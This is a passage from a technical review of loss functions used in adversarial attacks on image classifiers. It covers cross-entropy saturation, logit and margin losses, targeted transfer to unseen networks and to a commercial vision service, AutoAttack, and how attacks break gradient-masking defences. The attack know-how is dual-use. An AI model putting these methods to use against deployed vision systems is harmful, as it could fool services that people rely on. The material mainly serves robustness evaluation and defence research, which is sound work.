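Cross-entropy loses its advantage once a targeted attack has succeeded, because its gradient is scaled by one minus the target's probability. When the target's logit is 10 above the second-highest and the other classes are negligible, this factor is about 0.00005, and an attack that uses the raw gradient almost stops. If the logits were linear in the pixels, each further increase of 1 in this gap would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

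Over 250 steps, the target's logit levelled off under both versions of cross-entropy, while the two logit losses could push it further. The exact cross-entropy gradient never reaches zero, so the target's lead could keep growing very slowly, although Ozbulak and colleagues call the plateau a mathematical limit. Steps that use only the gradient's sign avoid the slowdown until the derivatives round to zero.

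A larger lead for the target class over the other classes is useful if the perturbation must still work after the image is altered, or on a network with different decision boundaries. It doesn't matter to a white-box attacker who only wants the target label, since the network already assigns that label to the image.

### Pushing the true class to the bottom

An untargeted attack can succeed and still leave the true class in second place. If a service shows its five most likely labels, the user will still see the right one. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* therefore measures the rank of the true class after the attack, from 1 for the highest logit to 1,000 for the lowest on ImageNet. It proposes a loss called relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from the cross-entropy on the true class:

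RCE = CE(y) − (1/K) Σ_k CE(k)

Here CE(k) is the cross-entropy the output would have if k were the correct label, which is log(Σ_j exp(z_j)) − z_k. The logarithm is the same for every k, so it cancels:

RCE = (1/K) Σ_k z_k − z_y

The loss is simply the mean logit minus the true logit. That mean includes the true class, but taking it out changes only the size of the loss:

RCE = ((K − 1)/K) · (mean wrong logit − z_y)

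Relative cross-entropy gives every wrong class the same class weight, whatever the current probabilities. On the cat picture, its derivatives are −0.667 for cat and 0.333 each for dog and truck, and they stay the same throughout the attack. The loss contains no exponentials, so it can't underflow.

Equal weights are poor for crossing the nearest boundary but good for lowering the true class's rank. Suppose the attacker could move the cat picture's three logits directly, starting from 2, 1 and 0. Dog draws level with cat after a distance of 0.71 when the attacker follows the margin, and 0.82 with equal weights. To push cat into last place, the attacker must also get truck past it. This takes a distance of 2.83 with the margin, which never raises truck, and 1.63 with equal weights. The disadvantage of equal weights at the nearest boundary grows with the number of classes. With a thousand classes,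 they need a distance about 41% longer than the margin does.

Real attackers can only change pixels, but the experiments show the same trade-off. The paper reports that relative cross-entropy is slower in the first few steps, but that after 20 steps it had put the true class last on essentially every image. The table compares it with the two usual losses at a budget of 16/255, on ResNet-50 and on two other networks that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation.

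| Loss | Average rank, ResNet-50 | Average rank, DenseNet-121 | Success, DenseNet-121 | Average rank, Inception-v3 | Success, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 390 | 15 | 76.5% | 5.5 | 34.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 34 | 75.4% | 7.5 | 34.8% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 72 | 75.8% | 13 | 36.8% |

All three losses changed the label of every image on ResNet-50 itself, so the ordinary success rate does not distinguish them. Relative cross-entropy also kept the true class at a lower rank when the images were altered. With Gaussian noise added, the average rank on ResNet-50 was 201 with relative cross-entropy, 71 with cross-entropy and 33 with the margin loss.

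The logit scale connects the three losses. A high softmax temperature makes the class weights more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the runner-up. Cross-entropy gave an average rank of 77 at a temperature of 0.01, 753 at the usual 1, and 999.6 at 8. The margin should be near the bottom of this range, and in the temperature comparison it is, with a rank of 55.5. The paper's other tables give about 390 for the margin on the same network, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Both figures are well below the 753 for cross-entropy at the usual temperature.

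### Untargeted transfer

The last four columns of the table show transfer results. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source network they can inspect, then tries it on a victim network they can't. If the attacker accepts any wrong class, the choice of loss makes little difference to the success rate. The gap between the best and worst loss was at most 4.6 percentage points across the five victims in that experiment.

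On CIFAR-10, relative cross-entropy had a slightly lower success rate against VGG-19 (96.1%) than the other two losses (both 98.4%), even though it again left the true class at a lower rank on average. A lower average rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean more misclassifications.

The number and size of attack steps can affect transfer far more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues got a transfer rate of 36.5% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 using ten cross-entropy steps of 1.6/255. The top-k experiments used 20 steps of 4/255 with the same loss and budget, and got 76.4% on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. The two victim models differ, but the top-k paper also varied step size and number directly and found that increasing either improved transfer. It links this partly to the larger L2 norm of the resulting perturbations.

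Changing the source image during the attack also improves transfer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack on cross-entropy transferred to ViT, a vision transformer, on 14.5% of images. Randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation raised this to 27.5%. A loss that rescales the confidences of the wrong classes and applies a temperature to the logits reached only 14.1%.

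### Targeted transfer and the single-logit loss

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer, because both networks must misclassify the image as the same chosen class. With three standard aids (momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing), the untargeted cross-entropy attack in the top-k paper transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on 99.3% of images. The targeted version transferred on 38.2%, even though it succeeded every time on ResNet-50 and used ten times as many steps.

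In 2021, Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a loss for targeted transfer attacks that only raises the target's logit, z_t. Although cross-entropy involves every logit, attacks using the single-logit loss transfer better, especially over several hundred steps. They attributed this to cross-entropy's vanishing gradient.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, examined how logits change during the attack. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its lead over the other classes rise quickly for a few steps. Then the lead stops growing, and the logits fall together. With the single-logit loss, the target's logit and its lead keep rising, although the logits of other classes rise too.

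Weng and colleagues argue that transfer depends on the logit lead, because the perturbation must cross the boundaries of a network the attacker has never seen. They kept cross-entropy but scaled down the logits before applying it, which they call logit calibration. If the lead would normally stop growing at 10, dividing every logit by 5 should let it reach about 50. Another version divides the logits at each step by the gap between the top two, as Yu and Xu do in MIFPE.

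The table shows how often the victim gave the target label. The budget was 16/255, and all the attacks used the same three aids.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 20 steps | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 300 steps | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, 300 steps | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 42.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Target's logit alone | 31.4% | 71.8% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
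| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 20 | 30.4% | 74.3% | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by top-two gap | 33.3% | 76.5% | 12.2% | 14.5% |

With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, the losses are within about 6 points of each other after 20 steps. Most of the difference appears later, as expected if cross-entropy stops making progress. Between 100 and 300 steps, cross-entropy gained 2.5 points, while the single-logit loss gained 7.8.

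### Does saturation explain the difference?

The vanishing-gradient explanation is incomplete. These attacks take signed steps, so a shorter gradient doesn't shorten the step, and a lead of 10 is too small for the gradient to round to zero. Momentum may be part of the explanation. If an attack adds up past gradients at their original lengths, the large early ones keep setting the direction long after the new ones have become tiny. The usual momentum rule avoids this by dividing each gradient by its total size before adding it.

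Class weights may matter as well. Dividing the logits by a constant prevents early saturation, but it also spreads the weight over more of the classes competing with the target. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, success peaked at 77.8% with a divisor of 5 and fell to 72.3% with a divisor of 100. Saturation alone would not explain this drop, because a larger divisor should still prevent it. Some extra weight on the strongest competing classes apparently helps in this case. With VGG-16 as the source, the more even weights did better.

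With a very large divisor, the weights become equal, and cross-entropy turns into the target's logit minus the mean of the others. On networks whose logits sum to about zero, raising that difference is the same as raising the target's logit alone. Weng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the last layer's weights, which also nearly cancel when summed over the classes. As expected, the 72.3% for a divisor of 100 is very close to the 71.8% for the single-logit loss.

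So in practice, the single-logit loss pushes the target away from all 999 other classes equally, while cross-entropy concentrates on the few with the highest probabilities. The targeted form of relative cross-entropy applies this equal push explicitly, and its transfer rates are similar. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* reports 70.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 9.3% to Inception-v3. It used 200 steps and a different step size, so the figures needn't match exactly.

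The choice matters most for difficult targets. Weng and colleagues repeated the transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with targets at different ranks in the original prediction:

| Loss | Second-ranked target | 200th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| Target's logit alone | 83.7% | 74.5% | 52.4% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 10 | 89.0% | 81.0% | 62.5% |
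| Cross-entropy, logits divided by top-two gap | 87.4% | 61.3% | 23.0% |

A second-ranked target has only one class ahead of it, and ordinary cross-entropy handles this reasonably well. The lowest-ranked target has to pass 999 classes, and here the top-two rescaling also does badly, although it too is meant to prevent saturation. While the target is still behind, the rescaling divides the logits by the gap between two other classes. If those two almost tie, the logits become very large and nearly all the weight falls on the pair. The attack then largely ignores the other classes ahead of the target, which may explain the poor result.

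Averaging over random targets can therefore make the losses look more alike than they are, and so can testing on few images. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, using perturbations computed jointly on four networks. The targeted attack succeeded on 16 images with the single-logit loss, 15 with the logits divided by 5, and 12 with the top-two rescaling.

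### Attacking through an ensemble

An attacker with several source networks can look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, combined this with a few queries to the victim:

1. Compute a perturbation that lowers a weighted sum of the losses on 20 source networks, starting with equal weights.
2. Try the altered image on the victim, and stop if it gives the target label.
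3. Otherwise, raise the weight of one source network in one trial and lower it in another, and compute a new perturbation for each.
4. Query the victim with both, keep the better one, and continue with the next network.

The targeted attack succeeded on more than 90% of images after an average of about three queries. In a test on 100 images with VGG-19 as the victim model, cross-entropy and the margin loss performed similarly. Cai and colleagues chose the margin loss because its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded.

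This is weaker evidence against the importance of the loss than it may seem. Each perturbation takes only ten gradient steps, and in Weng and colleagues' experiments the losses had barely separated after 20 steps. The use of 20 source networks also explains much of the attack's success. Even before their weights were adjusted, the perturbations transferred to DenseNet-121 on 75.5% of images.

The comparison also leaves out equal weights. Near the end of a successful attack, cross-entropy and the margin both concentrate on the highest-scoring classes other than the target, so they are likely to behave similarly. The choice of loss can still matter when the attack uses an ensemble. In the top-k paper, perturbations computed on two networks over 200 steps transferred to VGG-16 on 54.9% of images with cross-entropy and 81.7% with relative cross-entropy.

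### Transfer to newer architectures

Most of these victims are convolutional networks, which build up features from small areas of the image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and compare all of them with one another. Attacks computed on a convolutional network succeed less often against transformers. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), the single-logit loss gave average targeted success rates of 0.6% to 2.8% against three transformers, depending on the setting. Attacking many regions of the image at once with the same loss raised these averages to between 1.0% and 7.7%.

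*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares the single-logit loss with a margin-based attack on four transformers. In one set of tests, average targeted success was 9.5% with the single-logit loss and 12.1% with the margin-based attack. With DenseNet-121 as the source, both averaged 10.3%. After further fine-tuning of the perturbation using the network's internal features, the margin-based attack led by 2.4 and 1.8 points, respectively.

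*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) likewise places the logit margin attack among the three strongest of six earlier methods, a group that also includes the single-logit loss. Its own attack, built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, outperforms them. The choice of loss still makes some difference on current architectures, but the largest gains now come from other changes to the attack. Wang and colleagues used a learned combination of image transformations and reached 41.5% targeted success when transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to ViT, and 84.3% to Swin, another transformer.

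## Effects on classifiers with a defence

A defence can lower an attack's success rate in two ways. Adversarial training changes the classifier so that many images no longer have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Gradient masking makes adversarial examples hard to find without removing them. A better loss can only help an attacker find examples that exist, so it should help a great deal against gradient masking but little against adversarial training.

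Antoniou and colleagues attacked 25 networks, all trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations, using PGD with cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. They ran 100 steps with each loss, using the same step size and starting point. The gap in robust accuracy between the strongest and weakest loss ranged from 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points, with a median of about 1.5. The gap was much larger for a CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, which was trained with a new loss and without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 85.58% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR.

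Many defences do both things at once, which is why a standard test is useful.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 because so many papers had overstated the robustness of their defences with badly tuned attacks. Its settings are fixed, so the user has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
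2. Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat at each step, and it also tries nine targets.
4. Square, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. They are deliberately different because each fails badly on some network. On its worst network, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR.

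Croce and Hein included DLR to handle networks whose logits have an unusual scale. They also kept cross-entropy because it is widely used and did best against defences with a random component.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on 48 of 49 networks without such a component. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. The exception was a network whose developers had already used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, where AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy.

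### Cross-entropy and DLR with the same optimiser

AutoAttack's per-component figures are not a fair comparison of the cross-entropy and DLR losses, because DLR gets nine runs and cross-entropy gets one. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.28% under targeted DLR and 44.75% under cross-entropy, which makes DLR look stronger. When Croce and Hein gave each loss five untargeted restarts of 100 steps, the order reversed, with 44.56% for cross-entropy and 46.03% for DLR.

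Their tables contain matched figures of this kind for 39 networks under L-infinity budgets. DLR was stronger on 21 and cross-entropy on 18. The two losses were within 2.2 points of each other on 29 of the 39, with cross-entropy ahead by 0.2 points on average. DLR was stronger by 4 to 85 points on the other ten.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last two rows are two versions of the defence with the new training loss, which Pang and colleagues proposed.

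| Defence | Published claim | Cross-entropy | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.08% | 54.04% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 62.03% | 48.96% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 69.36% | 49.40% | 36.45% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 78.94% | 44.50% | 40.22% |
| New training loss, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 55.91% | 44.56% | 43.48% |
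| New training loss alone | 31.4% | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

Six of the ten networks with large gaps combine adversarial training with another technique, such as feature scattering or adversarial interpolation. Their published robust accuracies are all within 2.5 points of the accuracy Auto-PGD measures with cross-entropy. Switching the loss to DLR lowers the measured accuracy by 6 to 31 points, and the full AutoAttack lowers it further, to between 27% and 43%. These networks are therefore somewhat robust, but much less than they appear under an attack that uses cross-entropy.

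Cross-entropy tends to be the stronger loss against networks with more ordinary adversarial training. It was stronger than DLR on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, on six of the nine MNIST networks, and on the one ImageNet network. Its largest lead was 2.17 points, on a network trained with additional unlabelled images. Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses under L2 budgets.

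Across the 43 networks attacked under an L-infinity budget, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. About a quarter of the networks account for most of the 5.47-point difference between cross-entropy and DLR, so the difference on a typical network is smaller.

### Defences with a random component

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Croce and Hein usually averaged 20 gradients at each step against these defences, and measured accuracy over five evaluations. Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR in all nine tests, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

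Their explanation is that maximising cross-entropy minimises the classifier's confidence in the true class, so fresh randomness is less likely to bring back the right label. This is plausible but can't be the whole reason, because the largest gaps, from 3.5 to 5.4 points, came from six tests on a family of models in which, they say, the random component had little influence. In the three tests of other defences, the gap was at most 2.8 points.

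### The defence that replaced the training loss

Tramèr and colleagues studied the defence of Pang and colleagues in detail as one of thirteen that they broke. The defence trains a network g to turn each image into a vector of features. Every class i has a fixed centre μ_i in the feature space, and training pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its true class. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest centre. Its logits are the negative distances:

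z_i = −‖g(x) − μ_i‖

The original evaluation ran standard attacks such as PGD on the cross-entropy of these logits. When a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues first hypothesise that the usual attack loss no longer suits the network, so they looked at the logits. The highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, which means the features were almost exactly at one centre and far from the rest.

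A gap of 200 is far beyond the point where the cross-entropy gradient underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. This resembled defensive distillation, so they tried the fix that works there and divided the logits by a large constant. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. Dividing the logits does not change the classifier's decisions, so they took even this small drop as a sign that the original attack was faulty.

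A likely reason the division didn't help more is that the nine wrong logits were about equal. After division, cross-entropy gives those nine classes about equal weight, so the attack pulls the features towards nine centres at once, and the pulls partly cancel.

Their final attack leaves out the softmax and aims at one centre at a time. For each class i, it minimises

‖g(x′) − μ_i‖²

If the features get close enough to μ_i, the classifier must predict class i. With a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

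Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise the question of whether PGD with the ordinary logit margin would also bring accuracy near zero. Croce and Hein report that it reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence to between 0.47% and 1.88%, depending on the step size and the use of momentum. The special loss was therefore not necessary, though the diagnosis that led to it was right.

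With cross-entropy, the same six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD all left accuracy between 85.58% and 86.23%. The step sizes were very different, so such similar results suggest that most steps had no effect, as on the neural level sets network. Oddly, Tramèr and colleagues started from only 24%. When gradients are this close to zero, small details of the code may decide how many remain nonzero.

### Masking that a new loss cannot undo

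Sometimes the attacker has to fix the network as well as the loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that trains many small binary classifiers and compares their combined output with a code word for each class. Its implementation passed every output through a sigmoid, took the logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. This sequence is numerically very unstable. The defence appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which they regard as a clear sign of gradient masking.

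An attack that removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 to below 20%, compared with a published claim of 57%. A further version attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately with five restarts and counted any misclassified point found along the way as a success. It reduced accuracy to below 5%.

On other defences, changing the loss makes almost no difference. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. The gradient at one point then gives little information about nearby points, whichever logits the loss combines. On this defence, Croce and Hein measured 32.38% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 31.27% with DLR. The Square attack, which needs no gradient, reduced robust accuracy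 to 20.44%, and a longer run with ten restarts reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn against losses that an input can maximise without being an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues later gave the same warning about cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with five of the thirteen defences they studied. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that designing such attacks can't be fully automated.

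### Changing the loss during a run

If no loss is best on every network, an attacker can use several. The staged attack of Antoniou and colleagues, for example, switches losses during a single run of PGD. When they tested each loss alone, the margin loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on 22 of the 25 networks and cross-entropy did on two. The two losses tied on the remaining network.

Attacks that used the cross-entropy loss first and then the margin loss beat the better of the two losses used alone by about one point on CIFAR-10, and by an average of 0.81 points on six CIFAR-100 networks and 2.08 points on four ImageNet networks. Adding the DLR loss as a third stage made little difference.

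Changing the loss helped more than using a better optimiser. The three-stage attack used signed steps of a fixed size, without momentum. Antoniou and colleagues compared it with untargeted Auto-PGD on each loss and untargeted FAB, all with 100 steps and no restarts. The three-stage attack was stronger than the best of these on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.11 to 1.08 points.

Seven of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks also appear in Croce and Hein's evaluation with the same budget. On these, the three-stage attack left robust accuracy only 0.33 to 1.02 points higher than the full AutoAttack did, and AutoAttack can take almost 10,000 passes through the network per image. On the one ImageNet network in both evaluations, the gap was about 2.4 points, though the two papers used different numbers of test images.

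### Why a mixture beats each loss

Attacks with different losses can have similar success rates but succeed on different images. This is clear from Croce and Hein's results on two of the randomised defences they tested, because they ran only Auto-PGD on those two. On the first, robust accuracy was 30.1% under cross-entropy and 31.9% under DLR, but 26.3% when they used the better attack for each image. On the second, the figures were 21.5%, 24.3% and 18.2%.

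Two separate half-length runs achieve about three-quarters of the staged attack's gain. Class weights may explain why cross-entropy is the useful loss to combine with another, since the margin and DLR losses both rely mainly on the runner-up class.

The weights could also explain why the order matters and why adding the losses together works less well. An attack does better when it considers several wrong classes early on and concentrates on one near the boundary. A weighted sum does nearly the opposite, because the cross-entropy gradient is shortest when the classifier is most confident, so cross-entropy has the least influence on the sum at the start of the attack.

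Antoniou and colleagues suggest instead that switching losses makes the search explore a wider area. They measured the distance between successive points on three networks. With a single loss, PGD soon settled into a small area, and the distance rose suddenly when the attack switched losses. That fits their explanation, but their plots leave out the two-stage attack that switches from the margin loss to DLR, where switching brings no benefit. If the distance jumps there too, extra movement alone can't explain the gain.

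### Searching for the loss automatically

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, treat the loss as one of several choices that a program can make for each defence. Their tool chooses from three sets of components:

- the attack algorithm and its settings, such as the number of steps and restarts
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with an approximation
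- the loss, which can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities, with cross-entropy, the margin and DLR among the formulas

The search first looks for helpful changes to the network. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, one at a time. For each attack, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate remains. Each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on.

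The results on 24 defended networks again differ by type of defence. On five highly ranked networks with adversarial training, the robust accuracy measured by the tool was between 0.08 points lower and 0.02 points higher than that measured by AutoAttack, though the tool ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. On ten others, mostly with masked gradients, random components or detectors that reject suspicious images, it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images.

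The largest difference was on a network with a detector, where AutoAttack left 77.64% robust accuracy and the tool left 39.54%. The tool used a sequence of three attacks, including Auto-PGD on a margin between probabilities and Square on DLR. With a sequence of eight attacks, robust accuracy fell to 26.87%. The defence's developers had reached 31.6% with attacks they designed by hand.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the loss. When Yao and colleagues removed the choice of loss from their search, the search score fell by 3% on average on one group of defences. In a separate test, tuning the attacks' other settings made them 5.5% stronger on average. For a network protected by image compression and an extra layer that hides gradients, removing the layer was the main reason for a 10-point drop.

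The tool selected cross-entropy less often than DLR or the margin. Yao and colleagues see this as a reason not to use cross-entropy by default, and suggest that training against cross-entropy may make networks resistant to that loss in particular. In Croce and Hein's matched figures, however, cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on many adversarially trained networks, which doesn't support this as a general rule.

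### What a fair comparison needs

Papers that propose new attacks often compare them with older ones under unequal conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual problems as differences in networks, code and amount of computation. Counting steps doesn't equalise computation, because some attacks restart or tune their own settings internally. The benchmark instead counts every forward and backward pass and stops an attack when it reaches the limit.

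The step size can matter as much as the loss. Croce and Hein ran plain PGD on the adversarial interpolation network with steps of a tenth of the budget and twice the budget. The small steps left 67.00% robust accuracy with the margin loss and 59.16% with DLR, while the large steps left 57.87% and 46.72%. DLR is clearly stronger at either step size, but comparing the margin loss at large steps with DLR at small steps would make the margin loss look better. Large steps do not always help, since they weakened the attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues with both losses.

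To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment has to use the same optimiser, step sizes, starting points and number of restarts for every loss. Tuning the step size separately for each loss is also defensible if each gets the same amount of tuning. In either case, an image should count as robust only if the classifier was correct at every point the attack visited in every run. According to Cinà and colleagues, many implementations return only the last point, which may be worse than one the attack found earlier.

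The attack code needs checking too. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations. Implementations of the same attack could give very different results, and they found five programming errors.

Instead of choosing one perturbation budget, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area A under the curve. A stronger attack has a smaller area. They also combine all the attacks by taking the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which gives a best-known area A*. An attack's score, its optimality, is

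(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack succeeds on every image. If ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.1, A is 0.04 and A* is 0.03, the score is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. An attack that always matched the best known perturbation would score 1. The benchmark averages the score over several networks, and the AttackBench protocol also records running time and the number of queries.

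### Which losses lead now

Cinà and colleagues conclude that very few attacks outperform all their competitors. They rank complete attacks, so a high position may be due to the optimiser or the code as much as to the loss. Papers on individual losses isolate the effect of the loss better, but they differ from one another in their networks and step schedules.

Many papers have attacked the TRADES network for CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 0.031, which makes it a useful common reference. Every attack in the table except AutoAttack uses a single run of 100 steps. MIFPE is Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, and GAMA adds a distance term to the probability margin, then gradually removes that term.

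| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.47% |
| PGD, DLR | 54.39% |
| PGD, margin | 54.21% |
| Cross-entropy, margin, DLR in stages, fixed step size | 53.41% |
| Margin decomposition | 53.36% |
| GAMA | 53.29% |
| Cross-entropy, margin, DLR in stages, shrinking step size | 53.26% |
| MIFPE | 53.22% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

The three ordinary losses are 1.1 to 2.4 points behind AutoAttack. The five more elaborate attacks are within 0.33 points of it and within 0.19 of each other. Shrinking the steps improves the staged attack by 0.15 points, so the order of these five is weak evidence about which loss is better. In the evaluations covered so far, the lowest accuracy under attack for this network is 53.05%, from Gowal and colleagues' combined attacks. The accuracy under MIFPE is about 0.17 points higher.

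Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed these margins only slightly. Yu and colleagues' refined scaling factor barely improved on MIFPE, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity's untargeted attack came close to matching nine targeted runs. Liu and colleagues report that Sequential Difference Maximization beats AutoAttack by less than a point.

Most of the leading attacks begin with a loss that involves many classes and end with one that mainly compares the true class with the runner-up. On adversarially trained networks, the choice among these attacks now changes measured robustness by a few tenths of a point. For defences that mask gradients or add a detector, Yao and colleagues found that even AutoAttack can overstate robustness by tens of points. Attacking these defences may require adapting the network as well as the loss.
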